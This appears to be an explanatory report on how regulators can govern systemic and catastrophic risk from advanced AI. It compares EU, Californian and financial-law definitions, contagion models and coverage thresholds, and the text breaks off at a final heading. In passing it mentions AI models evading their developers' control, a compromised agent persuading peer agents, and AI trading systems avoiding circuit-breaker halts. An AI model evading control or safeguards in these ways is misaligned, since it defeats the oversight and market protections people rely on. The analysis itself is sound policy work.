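# How regulators can govern systemic and catastrophic risk from advanced AI

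## What systemic risk and catastrophic risk mean

The regulation of systemic and catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence deals with harms too large or too widespread for ordinary product rules and lawsuits to handle. The field is young; the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California passed its law on frontier developers in September 2025. The EU took its central term, "systemic risk", from banking, where it means something rather different.

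Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts without separate training for each. An AI agent is a model that has been connected to tools (a web browser, a code editor, a payment account) and can work through a task in many steps. Agents matter to regulators because their errors, such as a wrong payment, can take effect without a person acting on them, unlike a chatbot's wrong answer.

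The company that trains a model is its developer, which EU law calls a "provider". A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank, hospital or ministry, that uses the model in a product or service. Few companies develop frontier models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts roughly five to eight companies covered by the Californian law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that thousands of companies use models that trace back to a very small number of providers.

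A regulator can respond to these risks in three broad ways. It can require information, as California does when it makes large developers publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. It can set limits, as bank supervisors do when they cap how much a bank may borrow relative to its own funds. It can also intervene. Under the AI Act, for example, a "recall" can include disabling a system that deployers already use. Legal definitions determine where a regulator may use these powers, because a duty to manage "systemic risk" does not cover risks outside the definition of that term.

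### Systemic risk in financial law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the financial system as a whole. Article 2(c), as amended in 2019, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the working of the internal market and the real economy (production, jobs and trade) of the Union or of one or more member states. It adds that all types of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree".

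The definition of systemic risk requires both disruption to a system and damage beyond it. A bank that fails and is taken over by a rival without disruption creates no systemic risk, however much its shareholders lose.

Article 2(c) does not specify where the disruption must start. IADI's *Systemic Risk*, from the international association of deposit insurers, uses a stricter definition, in which an impairment of the financial system itself must cause the disruption. The difference matters for AI. Cecchetti and colleagues, who wrote for the Board's scientific committee, describe an AI failure in an energy grid or a telecom network that paralyses payments and trading and so becomes a financial crisis. Article 2(c) allows for such a case, but it may fall outside the Board's mandate, which Article 3 limits to risks "that arise from developments within the financial system".

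### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act attaches the same two words to another idea. Under Article 3(65), which appears with the Act's other definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
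- It can spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model into the products that other firms build on it.

Financial law defines systemic risk by its effects, which are that a named system stops working and outsiders suffer. The AI Act defines it by its source and names no system whose breakdown would count. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which is explanatory text, states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". On the wording of Article 3(65), a model with unremarkable capabilities therefore cannot pose a systemic risk, even though an unremarkable mortgage lender can be systemic in finance.

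Developers mostly encounter the definition through a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks. The chapter's examples include risks to critical infrastructure, economic security and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power.

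### Catastrophic risk in California

Catastrophic risk is simpler than systemic risk. It is the risk of very large harm, however it comes about. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

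People tend to quote those figures alone, and alone they mislead. The Brookings summary, for instance, gives fifty deaths or a billion dollars, which drops the serious injuries and two further conditions. The harm must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
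- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute also excludes some harms that would otherwise qualify, including those from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and those from lawful activity of the federal government. The threshold of 50 is evidently a judgement call. An earlier draft, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, set it at 100.

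### A broader account, and a quarrel over scope

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the EU has defined systemic risk too narrowly. They draw on finance, complex-systems theory and cybersecurity, along with definitions from climate research and nuclear safety, to derive four criteria: the scale of the expected damage; collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms; possible irreversibility; and complexity, especially the interconnection that lets one failure set off others.

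They then distinguish four levels at which AI can produce such a risk. A single model may underlie hundreds of applications. Several models may fail together because their developers trained them on similar data. A large platform may incorporate a model, as when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent. Or an institution such as a police force or a bank may use a model to help make decisions.

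Hacker and colleagues' main complaint is about the word "specific" in Article 3(65). It could refer to a category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, but then almost nothing would qualify, because older models carry the same categories of risk. It could refer to the level of risk, which would then have to be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Or it could mean only that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, whether or not other models have it too. They prefer the third reading but reluctantly conclude that the second is the correct interpretation of the law.

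This definition produces some odd results. A harm that shrinks as models improve is hard to call specific to the best ones, even if it remains large. They cite rates of false output of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for its successor, GPT-4; both models are old, but the decline still illustrates the problem. A model can also drop out of the class when a rival overtakes it, even if neither the model nor its use has changed. They would also delete the "Union market" condition, since damage to elections or to equal treatment may never show up clearly in a market.

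The people who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter favored a narrower scope. In their statement on publication, they said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and they urged the Commission to make clear that those duties cover only risks specific to frontier AI.

The two camps disagree less than it seems. Hacker and colleagues accept that a legislature may limit heavy duties to a few models, to spare small firms or to concentrate enforcement. They want the law to present this as a choice about coverage and to stop implying that other models cannot cause systemic harm. That seems right, and it would be a small change for the EU. But their own framework is too broad to set priorities. It has no thresholds, and its criteria count large-scale discrimination, false output and AI's contribution to climate change all as systemic. A regulator with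 forty staff and one year could use it to identify risks, but would still need another way to decide which to address first.

### Four test cases

Hard cases show the gaps between these definitions better than their wording does.

| Case | Article 2(c), financial law | Article 3(65), AI Act | SB 53 | Hacker and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person uses a model to make a pathogen | Misses, except for effects on finance | Catches | Catches | Partly |
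| A flaw in one model halts many banks | Catches | Doubtful | Misses | Catches |
| Shares in AI companies collapse | Catches, if the losses disrupt finance | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Human influence over institutions erodes slowly | Misses, except within finance | Partly | Misses | Catches |

Both AI laws cover the case of one person using a model to make a pathogen. Biological weapons fall under the first risk on the European code's list and the first behaviour on California's. Even so, either law might not apply in practice. On the reading of the European rules that Hacker and colleagues think correct, the frontier model must give an attacker significantly more help than older models do. California's exclusion for public information could cover much of what a model tells a novice. It is also a little strange to call this risk systemic, since one person with one model could cause the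 harm without a value chain or the failure of any firm. The code addresses this by counting "asymmetric impact", where a few actors cause disproportionate harm, among the traits that contribute to systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues' criteria of scale and irreversibility fit well enough, but none of their four levels describes a lone misuser.

The financial definition of systemic risk was written for cases like that of the banks. Cecchetti and colleagues describe this event, in which many institutions rely on one model and fail simultaneously when a flaw or a corrupt data update hits it. They add that the usual stress tests, which map what banks owe each other, capture it poorly. They also point out that EU macroprudential authorities have no power to regulate AI providers, so the authorities whose definition fits best can act on the banks but not on the source of the fault.

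The AI Act fits this case only in part. Its third condition describes the spread from one model into many services, but a developer could argue, probably correctly, that a botched update can happen to any widely used software and is not specific to high-impact capabilities. SB 53 does not cover the case at all, even if the losses run well past a billion dollars, because the model has not helped with a weapon, attacked anyone or evaded anyone's control.

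The shares of major AI providers could fall sharply without any AI system malfunctioning. In a footnote, Cecchetti and colleagues call these companies' high valuations an additional financial risk that could end in a sharp correction. Whether such a fall comes under Article 2(c) depends on who holds the shares and how much they borrowed to buy them. The financial system keeps working if shareholders absorb the loss, but parts of it may stop working if leveraged investors must all sell at once. SB 53 counts intangible property as property, so a fall in a large company's shares could exceed the law's billion-dollar threshold on an ordinary bad day. It is excluded only because the law also requires the harm to involve one of the model behaviours it lists. Both AI laws miss this case, but this is not a serious flaw because financial supervisors already have tools for it.

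Ministries, courts and companies could hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until the people nominally in charge can no longer judge or reverse what the systems do. SB 53 does not cover this gradual loss of control, because it does not arise from a single incident. Financial law covers only the part that happens in finance, where Cecchetti and colleagues list complete reliance on AI as a possible future source of systemic risk. They say such reliance could have lasting consequences for society even if the AI behaves ethically.

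Some of the AI Act's wording, such as "society as a whole", could cover the loss of human influence, and the code mentions democratic processes and concentration of power. Yet the code's named risk of losing control concerns people being unable to direct or shut down a model, which is different from people in an institution no longer wanting to. Each developer also assesses the risk from only its own models, so a loss that thousands of deployers cause together may not appear in any assessment. Hacker and colleagues cover this kind of loss best, with their criteria of collective and irreversible harm and their level for models inside institutions, although their own example is biased predictive policing rather than the loss of human influence as such.

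### Microprudential and macroprudential regulation

Microprudential regulation keeps each firm sound. A supervisor asks whether a bank has enough of its owners' money at stake to survive a bad year, and takes the state of the markets as given. *Macroprudential frameworks* (2014), from the Bank for International Settlements, compares this approach to setting one speed limit for trucks and cars, which ignores how much damage each vehicle would do in a crash and how crowded the road is. Most of the duties in SB 53 and the European code are microprudential in this sense, since they have each developer examine and manage the risks of its own models.

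Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the financial system sound when firms fail together or affect one another. *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003) was an early paper contrasting this approach with the supervision of individual firms. Borio later described the aim as limiting system-wide distress and, ultimately, its cost to the real economy. Each bank takes market prices as given, but those prices depend partly on what all the banks do. A macroprudential supervisor therefore resembles the asset manager in VoxEU's *We are all macroprudentialists now*, who cares about losses on the whole portfolio and so watches which holdings fall together. The rules are stricter for firms whose failure would do the most harm to others, and they change with the condition of the system. AI law has little of this so far. Hacker and colleagues cite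 earlier studies which found that the AI Act's concepts of risk still mostly don't extend to the whole system.

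## How an AI failure can spread, and why safe firms do not guarantee a safe system

Suppose a supervisor inspects ten banks and finds that each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the banks fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to plan for. If all ten depend on one AI model, and each bank fails exactly when the model does, the chance is 1 percent.

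The expected number of bank failures is 0.1 per year in both cases, but the shared model makes the banks fail together. If the banks are independent, there is a 9.6 percent chance of at least one failure in a year. Nearly always only one bank fails, and the other nine can take on its customers. With the shared model, the chance of any failure in a year is only 1 percent, but all ten banks then fail at once, leaving none to take on the customers. Inspecting any one bank gives the same result in both cases.

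Even if the shared model accounts for only a tenth of each bank's risk, all ten banks still fail together about once in a thousand years. Fallbacks help most when they are separate. If each fully dependent bank has a team that can do the work by hand and succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the other teams, the chance of losing all ten banks drops to 10⁻¹². If the banks instead share a second provider that works nine times in ten, the chance drops only to one in a thousand.

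### Routes of contagion

Cecchetti and colleagues start from five sources of systemic risk that financial supervisors already know. Banks owe depositors money on demand but lend it for years (liquidity mismatch). Many institutions face the same danger (common exposure) or have claims on one another (interconnectedness). Some services have very few suppliers (lack of substitutes). Investors who buy with borrowed money make booms and busts larger (leverage). Their shorter policy note identifies five features of AI that could make these risks worse.

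| Feature of AI | How it could add to systemic risk |
| --- | --- |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Firms and supervisors miss indirect exposures, and discover that a service has no substitute only when it fails |
| Few providers | One provider's trouble reaches many firms, which cannot switch quickly or cheaply |
| Uniform models | Firms take similar positions and react to news in the same way |
| Excessive trust | Firms extend a model to tasks it was not designed for, then abandon it abruptly after an error |
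| Speed | Firms react to a shock faster, and the reaction is harder to stop |

In the full report, difficulty of monitoring adds to all five sources of risk, while concentration and uniformity each add to four. These counts record only whether a link exists, and Cecchetti and colleagues state that a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four.

The simplest way for an AI failure to spread is through a shared supplier. In July 2024 (the report gives the year as 2025), the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled millions of Windows computers, and someone had to repair each machine by hand. That failure didn't involve AI, but a bad update to a widely used model, or a failure at the cloud company that runs it, could spread in the same way.

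Similar models can also do damage even when they work as intended. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) describe a "risk monoculture", in which institutions that look different share a view of risk because they use similar AI designs and buy the same data from vendors such as Bloomberg and S&P Global. Prices settle when traders disagree, because some buy what others sell. If the traders' models agree, they all sell at once, and the falling price triggers more selling. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that this problem predates AI, since risk managers were already learning from the same textbooks, and that four companies already supply more than half of the market for risk-management systems. It is still an open question how much AI adds to the problem.

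Financial authorities currently worry most about cyberattacks. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. He called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August 2026 (FSB 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his view that frontier AI may change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across markets, especially because financial firms depend on a few outside providers. Defenders have to guard against every flaw in such a provider's software, because an attacker can use a single one to reach all its customers.

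Bailey asked governments to make the safe release and deployment of models a priority. Many countries have no system for managing deployment, according to Seers's Reuters report on the same letter. Bailey asked financial firms to make sure they can restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on machines with nothing on them. He also expects that firms will have to patch software faster, which could cause new problems if their testing does not keep up. He warned of a market danger that requires no attack or malfunction. Investors have been borrowing more to buy shares, which could deepen a fall in markets priced on optimism about AI.

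Speed makes every other route harder to manage. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to compress crises that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours, leaving too little time for a central bank's committee to meet. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms withdrew from the market simultaneously, but Cecchetti and colleagues note that prices in such episodes have so far recovered quickly and few institutions have suffered. Circuit breakers, which halt trading once a price moves past a set limit, have helped. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that circuit breakers would contain AI systems able to anticipate the halt and avoid it by trading in other markets.

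### Who runs first

Danielsson and Uthemann formalize the argument about speed in a model of a run, adapted from earlier work on currency attacks. Many small investors each decide whether to run (sell, or withdraw their money) or stay. The system has a resilience θ, the share of investors it can lose before it breaks. Staying costs an investor c and earns b only if there is no crisis, so it yields b − c without a crisis and −c in one. Running yields zero. Nobody observes θ exactly, but each investor gets a private, slightly noisy signal of it.

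An investor whose signal makes running and staying equally attractive cannot tell how many others have seen worse signals, and so treats every share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that the share is below θ is then θ, so staying is worth bθ − c on average, which is zero when θ = c/b. A system suffers a run exactly when its resilience is below c/b. If b is twice c, the system breaks whenever it could not survive losing half its investors.

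Danielsson and Uthemann separately analyse three ways AI enters their model. The first is better information processing, which makes private signals more precise. This leaves the threshold unchanged but makes behaviour all-or-nothing, so fewer investors leave a sound system needlessly and more join a run on a weak one. The second is common information. When public signals are precise enough relative to private ones, calm and panic can both be self-fulfilling at the same level of resilience, and even a little coordinated misinformation could tip investors from one to the other.

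The third change is speed. Let a fraction μ of investors be AI systems that always get out when they try, while people succeed only with probability p. The threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

The bracket is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. If b is again twice c and human investors who try to get out succeed 60 percent of the time, the threshold is 0.30 with only human investors, 0.40 when AI controls half the money, and 0.50 when AI controls all of it. A system that can withstand the loss of 35 percent of its investors is safe in the first market but breaks in the other two, even though nobody has become more reckless or worse informed.

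The result is neat, but little of it depends on AI. AI appears in the formula only as a better chance of getting out, and people with faster banking apps would have the same effect. Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate b, c, p or μ from any market. They also conclude that AI will probably reduce daily volatility while making extreme events worse. This is plausible, but it goes beyond their model, which does not include the passage of time.

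Their main remedy is a central bank facility that lends automatically when a set trigger is reached. If the facility is known in advance, AI systems gain nothing by coordinating on a strategy that profits only if prices fall further. The drawback is that it may encourage financial firms to take too much risk. Cecchetti and colleagues list public safety nets among the causes of such risk-taking, and firms could count on an automatic one more easily.

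### Agents that share a model

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper dated 22 August 2026, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study fleets of AI agents rather than investors. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They assume that many agents run on one foundation model, that one agent's actions affect others, and that some harms are irreversible.

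Nagaraj and Lee's central result generalises the ten-bank example. They prove that when all members of a group share a model, the share of the group lost has a minimum that adding members cannot lower. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst small fraction of cases. If members fail independently, larger groups lose a smaller share. At a 1 percent failure rate, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of years is about 14 percent of a group of ten, but only about 2 percent of a group of a thousand. If members share a model that fails 1 percent of the time, the loss in those years is the whole group at either size.

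Errors can also spread from one agent to another. An error dies out unless the connections between agents exceed a critical level, above which it spreads through the fleet. Dividing the fleet into segments helps, but less so if a compromised agent can also persuade its peers, since persuasion may cross the technical boundaries between segments. Agents that defer to one another raise the minimum level of risk further. A shared model also attracts attackers. If the gain from an attack grows with the number of agents but the resources required do not, a larger fleet is more dangerous.

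The paper concludes that only prevention, including limits on dependence on any single model, can reduce the system-wide part of the risk, while monitoring and later repair cannot. For irreversible harm, this conclusion rests partly on an axiom that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That axiom fits a leaked secret well, but not a payment that a bank holds for an hour before sending. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it names calibration to real deployments as the main open problem. It shows what would follow if agents fail through a common model, but leaves open how often they do.

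### The argument for system-level regulation

The case for regulating the system as well as the firms has three premises: firms' failures are correlated, no firm bears all the harm from a joint failure, and no firm can observe the whole system. If all three hold, firms that are each prudent by their own standards will together take too much shared risk, and none will have the means or incentive to correct it.

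Firms that share an AI model can all fail at once, but the shared model may also be more reliable than the systems it replaced. A large provider can spend more on security than ten banks can separately. Suppose the shared model fails once in a thousand years and each bank's own system fails once in a hundred. Sharing then cuts the expected number of bank failures by nine tenths, but it is still worse overall if ten simultaneous failures do more than ten times the damage of ten separate ones. That is plausible for payments, because customers of a failed bank need another bank to go to, but not for ten firms that use the same model to write advertisements. The risk of simultaneous failure therefore supports system-level rules for some uses of AI but not others, and regulators can't tell which uses need them just by counting the firms that share a model.

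Nagaraj and Lee find that firms linked by contagion underinvest in prevention, in proportion to how far the harm from each one spreads. Limited liability adds to the problem, since owners can lose no more than they put in. Courts could reduce this underinvestment by making the responsible firm pay for the harm. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that AI providers should have "skin in the game", a financial stake in the outcome, but they say the law would first have to settle who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Even then, liability would not fully correct the underinvestment, because a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, and the largest losses, which are the concern here, could exceed that.

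The premise about seeing the whole system has the best historical support. A bank knows its own suppliers, but not necessarily its suppliers' suppliers, or how many rivals rely on them. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) recall in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that in 2008 nobody, including the regulators, had an overview of the market for structured credit, the repackaged loans at the centre of the crisis. Authorities keep data in separate silos, sometimes within one central bank. A typical developed country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, so supervisors have little to learn from, and they tend to discover which data mattered only afterwards.

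That is a serious objection to any regulator who promises to predict crises. It is weaker against one who wants to map dependence on AI, because a regulator can count the banks that rely on a model without knowing when the model will fail. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves propose a registry in which financial firms would list the AI systems they use in critical functions.

Researchers agree less on how regulators should respond. Cecchetti and colleagues think existing financial tools will probably be enough if they are recalibrated, though they allow that concentration and uniform models may require fundamental changes. Nagaraj and Lee would limit shared dependence directly. Their position looks stronger for failures that spread through a shared model, because extra capital helps a bank absorb losses but does not restart a payment system that has stopped.

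### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures that looked to many people like one event hit Microsoft's email and office software, American air traffic control, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Marriott hotel chain and the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft traced its outage to a latent defect in a network fix from the summer and said that AI was not the cause. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

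The air traffic failure is the best documented, and it shows how a failure can spread within a single network. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), technicians in El Dorado, Arkansas, forced through the installation of a router on a flawed fibre line. The installation set off a flood of messages that made radar and radio unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. The flood at times affected both the primary and backup lines, so the backup was not independent of the primary. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the country for more than four hours.

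Responsibility is still in dispute. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the contractor blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the manufacturer says its device worked as the installer had configured it. Such disputes are a problem for governing AI failures through liability alone, because a model is much harder to inspect than a router. More than 60 other routers from the same manufacturer shared the function that had caused the flood, and the FAA switched it off on all of them without waiting for the dispute to be settled.

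Only one of the outages has a documented connection to AI, and that connection is indirect. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, and organisations hurried to patch them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up after this patching, and that this was what happened at the NSA. Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote Senator Mark Warner as seeing "good reason to believe" that the disruptions in general were unintended results of making systems safer. The FAA outage fits this explanation only loosely, because the router involved was part of a programme to replace old copper lines, not a security patch.

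The week is therefore poor evidence that AI failures already spread from firm to firm. Unrelated faults sometimes cluster by chance, and after the first few, reporters and the public look out for more. But the NSA outage is an example of the trouble that Bailey warned in August faster patching could cause, and it points to a kind of correlation that the ten-bank example leaves out. Organisations that share software can fail in the same week even if nobody attacks it, because they are all rushing to repair it.

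## Which models and companies the rules should cover

A law on systemic or catastrophic risk needs a coverage rule, which decides who has duties under it, because no regulator could supervise every company that uses a chatbot to draft letters. Legislators can base the rule on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, the size of the company that made it, or how much of the economy relies on the model. The choice matters more as the duties get heavier. Wrongly covering fifty companies is a nuisance if they only have to publish a document, but a serious mistake if they need permission to operate.

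### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, sets out the case for using it to decide which models the rules should cover. Among models of one type, compute correlates strongly with capability, and it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers. Before training starts, a developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators could therefore use "scaling laws", the observed relationships between compute and performance, to predict roughly how capable the next model would be.

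For an ordinary language model, training compute is about 6 × N × D. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token, and in about four more when the training process works out how to correct the model. With 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is

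6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶, so this model is well above the first and at little more than a third of the second. The developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N counts only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token would need only 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations for the same text, which is below both thresholds.

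The EU presumes that a model above its compute line poses systemic risk, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California's line is part of a fixed definition, but SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company above the compute line must still publish basic facts about each model it releases and report critical safety incidents.

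New York's original law, described in the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, differed in design from California's. New York amended the law in March 2026, before it took effect, and Illinois followed the Californian model in July. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and finds that all are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

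| Law | Models covered | Developers with the fullest duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, but rebuttable; the Commission can designate others | Any provider of such a model |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million |
| New York, original text | Above 10²⁶ and over $100 million in compute cost, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million in total compute cost |
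| New York, final text (in effect from January 2027) | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California |

The states still differ in what they require. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, points out that only Illinois requires independent third-party audits of developers' safety practices. New York's amendment also left a gap in coverage. A laboratory that spent $2 billion of its investors' money on training frontier models and sold nothing would have counted as a large developer under the original text, but not under the final one.

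The 10²⁶ compute threshold has little scientific basis. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) traces it to a 2023 executive order by President Biden, issued when no model on the market had used that much compute. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a rule meant for a handful of models will soon cover many that are far from the frontier.

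A training-compute threshold can also miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, even though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Reasoning models get part of their ability from computation they do while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

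Even how to count training compute is open to dispute. SB 53 includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list several other questions, such as whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. Companies near the threshold will have an incentive to choose the answers that keep them below it.

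Legislators could offset some of this by updating the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. An earlier draft of California's law let the attorney general adjust which developers it covers, but legislators removed that power, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether developers can know in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour thresholds based on compute or money over thresholds based on capability.

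### Measured capability

Regulators worry about what a model can do. A definition based on capability would treat two equally dangerous models alike, however their developers made them, and would not go out of date as training became cheaper. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write such a definition and update it regularly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulators can yet use dangerous capabilities to decide which models to cover. Researchers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and the capabilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to test for. A developer whose duties begin when it discovers a dangerous capability also has a reason not to look for one. This last problem seems decisive against using capability as the only criterion, because someone must be required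 to test before the results exist. The law therefore needs another way to identify who must test.

The EU avoids part of the problem by using both compute and capability. A model above the compute threshold is covered without any capability test. A model below it is also covered if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate one whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. But a developer above the threshold that wants an exemption benefits from tests that understate its model's capabilities, so the exemption is reliable only to the extent that the regulator can check those tests.

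### The developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and they expect the list of such firms to change more slowly than the technology.

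They mainly argue that many of the risks are not tied to any one model. A thief could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, even if each used little compute. Rules for companies also avoid the question of when a modified model counts as new. A developer could report regularly on all the models it is training, storing or deploying, and separately when it makes a major decision that raises the risk.

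Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a financial product than a drug. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. They answer that bank supervisors and courts already have tests for common control, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far below the spending threshold. They admit they have no very good answer to this beyond investing heavily in more resilient infrastructure. The findings in California's SB 53 similarly state that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic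 risk in future and may need further legislation.

The paper makes a stronger case for what the duties should cover than for what should trigger them. A threshold of one billion dollars is as arbitrary as one of 10²⁶ operations. The sample definition also covers only research that aims at models with reasoning or adaptability comparable to typical human cognition, which brings back the dispute about capability that the paper was meant to avoid. The paper accepts a compromise as a sensible intermediate step, in which training a large enough model triggers duties that cover the whole company. SB 53 already goes some way towards this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law's thresholds as both developer-based and model-based, and large developers must publish how they handle security, governance and internal use.

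### Designation by the US financial council

American financial regulators have argued for years over when to single out a company for stricter oversight. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 crisis, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a financial company that is not a bank, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve under stricter standards. Two thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must agree that the company's distress, or the nature, size, concentration or interconnectedness of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability.

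The statute does not require the threat to be likely, and the council has changed its position on how much likelihood should matter. Under guidance from 2019, it had to deal first with risky activities across the market, through existing regulators, and designate a company only if that failed. It also had to estimate how likely the company was to get into distress and whether the benefits of designation justified the costs. In 2023 the council made designation easier by dropping all three steps, because it wanted to be able to respond to a threat wherever it came from.

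A proposal in the Federal Register (2026), dated 30 March, would restore the cost-benefit test and the estimate of likelihood. It would also raise the threshold from conditions that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy to an impairment that could inflict "severe damage" on the economy. The council's stated reasons are analytical rigour and economic growth. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026) notes that the test and the estimate are consistent with the 2016 court ruling that overturned the designation of the insurer MetLife. The council had designated only four companies under this power, and the last left the list in 2018.

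Under an AI version of the 2026 proposal, regulators would probably designate almost no companies. The council can estimate an insurer's chance of distress from market prices and decades of accounts, but nobody has comparable data on how often frontier models have serious failures. The proposal does soften the test by not requiring the council to show that distress is reasonably likely. Still, a legislature that wants to designate AI companies would do better to base the decision on the damage a failure could do, and let supervisors assess its probability later. It would also need to pass a new statute, because the council's power covers only financial companies.

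### How much depends on the system

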